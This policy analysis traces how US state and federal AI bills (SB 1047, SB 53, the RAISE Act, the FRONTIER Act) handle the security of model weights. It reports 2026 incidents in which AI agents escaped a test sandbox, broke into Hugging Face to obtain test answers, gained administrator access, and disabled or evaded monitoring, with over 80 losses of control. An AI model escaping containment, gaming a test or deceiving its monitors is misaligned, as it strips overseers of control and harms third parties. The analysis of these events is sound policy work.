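Early versions of SB 1047 were looser than later ones because they exempted some developers from the security duty, but stricter because the clause did not yet include the word "reasonable". The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the version of March 20, which exempted a developer that made a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that its model would have a "hazardous capability", such as helping to build a biological weapon. Other developers had to implement protections appropriate to the risks.

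The April 16 version of the California bill renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It also contained the bill's most explicit language on weights, requiring that the protections prevent "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, or inadvertent release or escape of the model weights".

The same version of SB 1047 required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practices and relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the Frontier Model Division, a new state body. The spring versions of the bill therefore contained something close to a minimum standard set by an agency, which was stronger than the "reasonable" standard in the version that reached the governor.

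That power was gone by July, when developers only had to "consider" guidance. Meanwhile, the security duty had been extended to every covered model, after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed in June to eliminate the exemption. By the summer the clause no longer mentioned the theft of weights separately, but this probably made little difference because stealing weights requires unauthorized access, which the clause still covered.

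The amendments of August 2024 loosened the bill's general standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which the lawyer Nathan Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsoring organisations. They also added "reasonable" to the start of the security clause, as the California Legislature's text of August 22 shows. This second change had a modest practical effect, because the protections already had to be only "appropriate", but it gave a developer a better argument that some precaution would have cost too much or did not yet exist.

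The August amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The bill had first placed it in the Department of Technology, with power to issue standards, set up accreditation for outside assessors and advise the attorney general. In June the Assembly committee had moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. After the August amendments, the agency itself took over the Division's main tasks of updating the computing threshold, issuing non-binding safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin attributed this change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The Board remained and grew to nine members, including an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the agency needed its approval for regulations and guidance.

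| Version | Models under the security duty | Level of security | State body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March and April 2024 | Covered models, unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities | "Appropriate" to the risks, plus binding guidance | Frontier Model Division |
| SB 1047, June and July 2024 | All covered models | "Appropriate" to the risks | Division under a five-member Board |
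| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | All covered models | "Reasonable" and "appropriate" | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board |
| SB 53, 2025 | Unreleased frontier models of large developers | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | No dedicated body |

### The objection that nobody can stop a state

*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, called the clause's naming of advanced persistent threats the bill's "single biggest flaw". The essay argues that no network can keep out a patient and dedicated adversary, because every network depends on software and people, and an attacker can exploit both. Heavily fortified networks have repeatedly been breached in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Penalizing a company for failing to stop such an attacker would therefore punish it for something beyond its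 power.

The essay also argued that an AI developer would pay for failures in other companies' products, because security software vendors exclude nearly all liability in their licence terms. It added that the bill's audit requirement would create a new way for attackers to get in, because employees readily open attachments that seem to come from their auditor. It favoured regulating software vendors first, at the federal level.

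Readers of the essay replied that the clause didn't make developers liable for every successful attack, since a developer with appropriate protections would be in compliance even if a thief got through. This was a fair reading even of the wording the essay quoted, which predated the August amendments and lacked the word "reasonable". The final text, which included it, supported the reply more strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care doesn't require anyone to prove that something is safe, ensure that nothing ever goes wrong or take every possible precaution. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law.

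The essay made a stronger argument in reply, that a breach would lead to an investigation, which would almost certainly find fault with the developer. Missing precautions do look obvious in hindsight, and the bill offered no safe harbour (a list of measures that would have guaranteed compliance). But it did tell courts assessing reasonable care to consider whether a developer's safety and security protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models, so a company that matched its peers would have had a decent defence.

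If, as RAND judged in 2024, no developer could yet stop attacks by the most capable states, a court was unlikely to find a developer unreasonable for failing to stop one. The bill named state attackers, but it would mostly have caught developers who neglected precautions their competitors took. The objection therefore overstated the burden on developers, though some supporters may also have expected more protection from the clause than it would have given.

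The point about auditors was sound, though a legislature can deal with it by controlling how auditors work, as Illinois later did.

### What the AI companies asked for

Of all the developers, Anthropic left the most detailed record, in two letters. In the first, on July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the committee amended it. Anthropic wanted every covered developer to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but wrote that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred against a developer that had no protocol, didn't implement the one it had or lied about it, or whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

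Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for detailed rules. The company had spent months drafting its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might be wrong about what works. It asked the committee to eliminate the Frontier Model Division and extend the incident-reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days.

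Anthropic's long list of proposed changes did not include deleting or weakening the cybersecurity clause. The bill at that stage allowed a court to order a developer to delete a dangerous model, and Anthropic suggested "full securing" instead, in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store those to a high security standard. However, Anthropic's general principle that the state should not enforce the contents of a protocol would have greatly weakened the clause, because the state could not have objected to weak security until a catastrophe had happened.

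Calvin's overview shows that the legislature accepted parts of this in August, removing the Division from the bill and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". The letter, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, mentioned two ways the bill could still be enforced before harm occurred. Auditors would check compliance with all of its requirements, including the vague duty of reasonable care, and the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction at any time.

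The injunction was the bill's best tool for protecting weights, because a court could have ordered a developer to fix its security before anyone stole a model. Anthropic called it "a vector for overreach". Calvin answered that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary". Theft of weights is a good example of irreparable injury.

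OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should set rules on the national security risks of AI, and that a state law might slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize any provision of the bill. Meta mainly objected to liability for openly released models, which other people can modify.

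By contrast, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, called the decision "a tough call" but concluded that California should probably pass the bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024).

Investors and trade associations mostly argued that the bill would hurt growth. NVCA (2024), the national venture capital association, warned that it could stifle innovation, harm California's economy and undermine American leadership in AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. The Assembly committee countered that the requirements were "not onerous" and broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

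### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), his concerns were about which models the bill covered. He argued in his veto message that computing and cost thresholds were the wrong way to decide what to regulate, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

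Newsom did not cite the security of model weights as a reason for his veto. The phrase "false sense of security" in his message refers to the public's confidence that a law on large models would control the technology. He also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

His argument also doesn't fit theft very well. How a customer uses a model may be a good guide to the risk of that use, but a thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, however customers were using it. A threshold based on training cost is cruder than one based on danger, but it roughly identifies the weights that are most expensive to reproduce and so most tempting to steal. The veto message doesn't address this difference between customer use and theft.

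### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to recommend an alternative, according to a California State Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

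The report took no position on any particular bill. It mainly argued that governments and the public knew too little about what developers were doing, so the first step should be to require more information. It recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events. It listed security among the subjects on which developers should be more open, along with how they acquire data, their safety practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models in use. SB 1047 would have required developers to have security measures, while the report mainly recommended that they disclose them.

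Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed the report closely. It began the year with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, a few weeks after the report appeared, Wiener added transparency duties, which he presented as carrying out its recommendations. The July version also required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement in September. The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 when it first voted on that bill, and it passed SB 53 by 37 to 0.

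The result looks much like what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Developers must publish a plan and follow it, but the state doesn't prescribe what the plan contains. The 15-day reporting deadline is also the one Anthropic suggested. The result leaves out what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its plan was deficient.

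Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, citing the lessons of SB 1047 and the working group's approach. It said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them. The law's resemblance to Anthropic's position doesn't prove that the company designed it, since the working group reached a similar position by its own argument and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

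### The RAISE Act before and after the bargaining

New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, borrowed from SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write and implement a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. By definition, the protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" for models within the developer's control. If successfully implemented, those protections had to "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorized access or misuse, including by sophisticated actors, leading to critical harm.

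Because the definition required reasonable protections, a document that described only a password and an annual training course would arguably not have counted as a safety and security protocol. A developer that deployed a model relying on that document would have broken the law. The attorney general could therefore have challenged the quality of a plan as well as a developer's failure to follow it.

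The New York standard was still narrower than California's. It required protection before deployment, whereas SB 1047 required it before training started, and therefore before any partly trained weights existed. The New York clause also covered only access or misuse "leading to critical harm", so a developer might have argued that it did not apply to the theft of a harmless model. But the New York act set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

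The amendments the governor negotiated removed the security standard, the prohibition on deployment and the duty to report thefts of model weights that raised the risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fines by 90% and replaced the threshold of $100 million in computing spending with California's revenue threshold. In return, legislators kept a 72-hour reporting deadline and gained the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

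Hochul's stated reason was consistency. When she signed the act, she presented it as building on California's law and giving the leading technology states a common benchmark. California had no such law when the New York legislature voted in June 2025, but Newsom signed SB 53 before Hochul acted on the bill. His earlier veto of SB 1047 had led to SB 53, which Hochul took as her model, so the veto also helped remove the security standard in New York.

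She was also under pressure from the industry and from Washington. Technology groups lobbied against the June text, a political fund backed by AI investors announced a campaign against Bores, and President Trump issued an order against state AI laws the month she signed the bill. Public statements don't show how much each of these influenced her. Developers' specific public complaints were again about other parts of the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June that some definitions were too broad and that minor technical violations might lead to multimillion-dollar fines. Anthropic had no official position on the bill at the time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the negotiated version in December.

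### Opposition to security duties, or to regulation?

Very little of the recorded opposition was about security itself. The essay on state attackers criticized the security clause directly, but it was a forum post by a critic who disliked the whole bill. OpenAI objected to state regulation, Meta to liability for open models, investors to the harm to innovation, Newsom to which models the bill covered, and Hochul to a mismatch with California. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that "regulatory incentives to invest in safety and security are needed". The security standards seem to have been dropped mainly because they were in bills that people opposed for other reasons.

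This evidence is limited because a company that wants to defeat a whole bill has little reason to list every clause it dislikes, and it would look bad complaining in public about a duty to guard against theft. Private lobbying may also have been more specific than the letters. Neither state's legislature voted on a bill about weight security alone, so nobody had to say whether they would accept one.

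Anthropic's letters raise an objection that also applies to security requirements, though it doesn't mention them. The company opposed letting the state decide what a safety plan must contain and enforce those requirements before any harm occurred. A protection standard for model weights does both. But Anthropic tied its objection to the immaturity of the field. In August 2024, Amodei told Newsom that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps "in as little as 2-3 years". The two-year mark passed in August 2026.

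## What have the disclosure laws revealed so far?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 has a record to examine, and in its first eleven months the public has learned fairly little from it about how well developers guard their weights. OpenAI's published framework lists sensible precautions but doesn't identify the attackers they should stop. The public learned of the year's best-known security failures from company announcements, a hacked company and a state investigation, and SB 53 apparently didn't require anyone to report them.

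### The published frameworks

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on December 19, 2025. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the risks of cyberattacks, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic presented much of the framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It had endorsed the bill in September 2025, predicting that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did.

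OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Two of its twenty pages deal with security. The table lists what OpenAI commits to in those pages and what readers still can't learn.

| Subject | OpenAI's commitment | Left open |
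|---|---|---|
| Attackers | None named | Whether the defences should stop criminals, insiders or states |
| Unreleased weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls, "e.g." multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs | How many people have access, and which actions need approval |
| Access to unreleased models through an interface | Authorized personnel only, with regular reviews, rate limits and monitoring | The limits themselves; OpenAI "may" log the granting of access |
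| Data centres | Access controls and inspections | Who inspects, and how often |
| Insiders | Screening, regular training, monitoring for unusual activity, and models run in sandboxes with outgoing traffic restricted by default | How deep the screening goes, and the exceptions to the default |
| Outside standards | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; SOC 2 Type II audits | Any standard written for model weights |
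| Redactions | None marked | – |
| Changes | A published changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update | – |

The outside standards give some independent assurance that OpenAI does what it describes, but they are general. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company assesses its risks and chooses controls to deal with them, and an outside certifier checks that it manages this process properly. The other three ISO standards extend the scheme to cloud services and personal data. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company has described worked over several months. Many ordinary software companies hold the same certificates, which don't measure whether a company could keep out a state hacking group.

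The most important gap in the table is the missing information about which attackers each company's security is meant to stop. Without it, a company where 2,000 employees could each copy the weights with one colleague's approval could publish much the same text as a company that had reached RAND's SL4. Naming the attackers wouldn't help a thief much, and in its August risk report, Anthropic named the ones it can't stop.

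OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, for example by how much a model could help with a cyberattack, but it doesn't link those tiers to its security measures. The same list of controls applies to a model that can troubleshoot known attacks and to one that can find new vulnerabilities in critical systems on its own. The company says only that it allocates its security resources according to risk.

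The wording affects how much of this California could enforce. OpenAI states without qualification that it uses encryption and continuous monitoring, so it would break the law if it stored unreleased weights unencrypted. But it mentions approval by several people only as an example of an access control. If the attorney general found that one engineer had copied weights alone, OpenAI could argue that it had never promised to require a second person's approval for every copy.

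OpenAI discloses some details that SB 53 does not require, including its staff screening, guarded buildings and limits on who may use an unreleased model. It probably does so because of European rules, since the security appendix of the EU code has nearly the same headings as OpenAI's disclosure.

Besides the documents they wrote for the law, both companies have older, voluntary safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. A developer can therefore put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and the ones it is surest it can keep in the legal framework. SB 53's fine for ignoring one's own plan applies to the legal framework, while the voluntary policy would matter mainly under the ban on misleading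 statements.

The first yearly reviews are now coming due. National Law Review notes that developers must review their frameworks at least annually. OpenAI promises an assessment at least every twelve months from the day California's law took effect, which makes the first one due by January 1, 2027. OpenAI's lawyers choose the factors that the assessment will consider. If the assessment finds a failure to follow the EU code, OpenAI promises to write and carry out a plan to fix it, but it makes no such promise for California.

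How much detail a framework should contain is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and written with twelve others, lists this among the choices California must make at the start, along with which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. The report describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices and then verifies what they claim. Its contributors support the law's general approach, and some have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and another at Anthropic.

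### Promises that outsiders can check

Critics have twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, both times over a model release. First, in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had described it as the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

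The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, made the second accusation in September. It alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

A watchdog can pursue a promise to publish an assessment because publication is public, but outsiders can't see whether OpenAI logs access to its weights or reviews who has that access. A developer could neglect its security promises for years without drawing a similar complaint, unless an employee spoke up or a thief got in. Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

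### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to California's later complaint, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets but hadn't affected any other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

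None of these accounts describes a theft of OpenAI's weights, but OpenAI acknowledged in a report on August 26 that its models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The state alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. An administrator can often read or copy whatever a system holds, so the episode's most important open question for weight security is whether those systems held weights or gave a route to them.

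In its framework, OpenAI promises sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic, the kind of barrier that failed. The failure doesn't prove a violation, since OpenAI did run the models in a sandbox and an inadequate one may still satisfy the promise. The framework's risk processes also apply only to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, so they might not cover a model still in testing. The framework is undated, so a reader can't tell from it alone which wording applied in July.

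California concluded that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident clearly didn't fit, because it requires physical injury or enormous damage.

The part on deception is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. It exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's test was about hacking. The attorney general has since alleged that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If that describes the July agents, the state must have concluded that the episode did not meet the definition's other requirement, a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That conclusion is debatable, since hundreds of agents had just attacked another company without permission.

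In early October, OpenAI announced a discovery that may come closer to the definition. According to the lawsuit, as reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), agents that OpenAI was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deception during ordinary work, OpenAI couldn't explain it as part of a test. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent the state a report, and SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests.

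Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower law. Given the events of July, Wiener has a good argument on incident reports. SB 1047 would have required a report when an incident increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. OpenAI could still have argued that an attack on five datasets did not increase that risk, but the argument would have been about danger, which regulators want to hear about early.

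On August 21, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Constantin describes it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal controls.

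The proposed definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover a foreign intelligence service that copied OpenAI's own weights, because no model would carry out the theft and no third party's information would be involved. California could therefore adopt the definition and still not hear about the theft of a frontier model. The definition also would not cover agents that broke only into OpenAI's systems, although the separate request on cybersecurity might.

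### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

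The suit relies on two much older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still help the state's case, because a business practice that violates another statute counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

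Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI:

- deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models, although it builds them into the versions it releases;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources;
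- learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later;
- failed to comply with its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

The complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. An investigation under ordinary powers therefore revealed more than 50 incidents that the documents and reports published under SB 53 had not. Some may have been minor, since the count does not measure severity.

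OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

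The choice of law makes sense if the state wants better safeguards, because a judge can find a practice unfair or a nuisance regardless of what the developer promised in its own plan. The complaint asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. Bonta is using laws that already existed when SB 1047 failed to seek the kind of injunction that bill would have allowed. If he wins, a court will have decided after an incident what level of protection was necessary, much as it would have under a duty of reasonable care.

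The fines may be smaller than under SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

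The case concerns models that attacked other people's systems, so it won't directly decide how well a developer must protect its weights. But if running tests in a weak sandbox is a public nuisance, an attorney general could argue that storing a dangerous model behind weak security is one too. That case would be harder to win, because the July incident had an actual victim, while a theft of weights may harm nobody for a long time.

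Federal officials may be looking at the same problems. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, but over harm ChatGPT allegedly does to its users.

### Two incidents in October

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. The intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme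 for outside security testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

SB 53 did not require a report, since the intruders did not access any model weights and hurt nobody. California treats personal data more strictly than weights, so Anthropic could have to notify people about a stolen payroll file but not have to tell the state about a model theft that hurt nobody. The state's general data-breach law requires a company to notify residents when an intruder acquires certain unencrypted personal information, such as Social Security numbers, even if nobody is harmed.

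In the other case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Again, no report was required. If the accusation is true, the device could have exposed executives' conversations, which might include research plans and technical methods. SB 53's security clause protects none of this information. OpenAI's framework covers personnel screening and monitoring for anomalous activity, but its physical security commitments apply to the buildings that house its computers, not to a conference room.

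### What the first incident report can settle

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report should show whether developers have reported any incidents, but it may not show which developers did. SB 53 requires the office to combine the information, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few large developers, even a short description might identify one, which gives the office a reason to include little detail.

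A report that lists no thefts of weights would mean only that no developer had reported a theft that led to death or injury. The report may also omit OpenAI's 80 losses of control, if the state judges them as it judged the attack on Hugging Face. Ziosi and others argue in the Carnegie report that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The state may know more than it can publish. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Anthropic described these summaries as confidential when it endorsed the bill. They could describe agents that evade monitoring, or the danger that a model copies its own weights, well before anyone is hurt. The attorney general must also start publishing a yearly report, without names, on what whistleblowers have told the state,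 which should at least show whether employees are using the channel.

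## What would the FRONTIER Act of 2026 require?

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights to the federal government, even if the theft harmed nobody. The three state laws don't require this. The Act would also order a federal official to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including the part on weights. These could require private developers to meet a protection standard or only to complete more detailed paperwork, depending on how that official and the courts read one short subsection.

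Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan and four other members on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it turns one part of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislation. The text below is from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced.

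### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by what they spend on AI and what they earn. Placement in the two upper tiers depends on the combined figures for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, recalculated every month. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model |
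| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

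AI spending includes training, evaluation and security, regardless of how the company accounts for it. This test covers many of the start-ups that the state laws do not. A company that earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI would need a framework under the federal bill, but not under SB 53.

A developer must pass both financial thresholds to count as large. A laboratory with almost no sales stays in the bottom tier no matter how much it spends, so it would have to report the theft of its weights but not protect them. The bill would also leave out some companies that the states cover. For example, a software company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $300 million on AI would need a framework in California but not under the federal bill.

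The official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to that model's developer.

### The framework and the yearly audit

A large developer would have until one year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualified as one, whichever is later, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. As in the states, the developer would have to follow a plan it writes itself. The framework would have to include information on how the developer handles nine subjects, the seventh of which is "[c]ybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

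The bill's wording differs slightly from the state clause and mostly improves on it. It replaces "unreleased" with "nonpublic", so a developer could no longer argue that a commercial model's weights lose their protection when the model launches. It also drops the phrase "by internal or external parties", which removes the question of whether a model that copies itself out counts as a party. But the clause still omits unauthorized access, and it still covers only cybersecurity, not guards or staff vetting.

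Developers could redact the published framework on much the same grounds as state laws allow, but they would have to send the full version to the Commerce Department. One office would then hold the detailed security plans of every large developer, which would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The bill orders the office to restrict staff access to incident and risk reports, but not to unredacted frameworks.

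The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one. The auditor checks whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

The bill restricts false statements less than the state laws do. Its main ban covers only knowing falsehoods in the reports that developers publish with new models. Separate fines apply to false information in a registration statement and to material misrepresentations that a very large developer makes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, after an IVO's assessment. A large developer that misled customers about how well it followed its framework would break the state bans but none of these rules, though it would still owe a penalty for not following the framework.

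### Could the minimum requirements become a protection standard?

Section 3(b) is the most important provision for model weights. It would give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue "regulations establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations would have to address every subject on the framework list, including model weights, and the Under Secretary would have to review them at least once a year. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill doesn't require Senate confirmation.

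The difficulty is that the minimum applies to a framework, and a framework is a document. Take again the imaginary developer whose 2,000 employees can all open the server with a password. The Under Secretary might issue any of these rules:

- A framework must state how many people can copy unreleased weights.
- A framework must require a second person's approval before anyone copies unreleased weights.
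- A framework must keep unreleased weights safe from the leading state hacking groups.

The developer could satisfy the rule on numbers by writing "2,000", but the rule on approval would force it to change what it does. It would have to put the approval requirement into its framework, and the bill requires it to comply with its framework, so the rule would set a minimum for the developer's security as well as for the document. The rule on state hackers would go further, because it would require the developer to achieve a result by whatever means work.

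There is a good case that the bill permits the approval rule. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing and reducing catastrophic risk. A protocol is a procedure, and a minimum requirement for a procedure naturally concerns what people must do. Section 4(a) already lists the subjects a framework must cover, so regulations that only repeated the list would achieve nothing, and courts try not to read a provision as having no effect.

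A developer challenging the rule would also have arguments. Section 4(a) requires only "information relating to how" the developer secures its weights. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The June draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce set "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for reducing catastrophic risk, and the July bill omits those words. The developer could add that Congress left the IVOs to judge whether safeguards are good enough, and only for the largest companies. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the Under Secretary could not be sure of winning.

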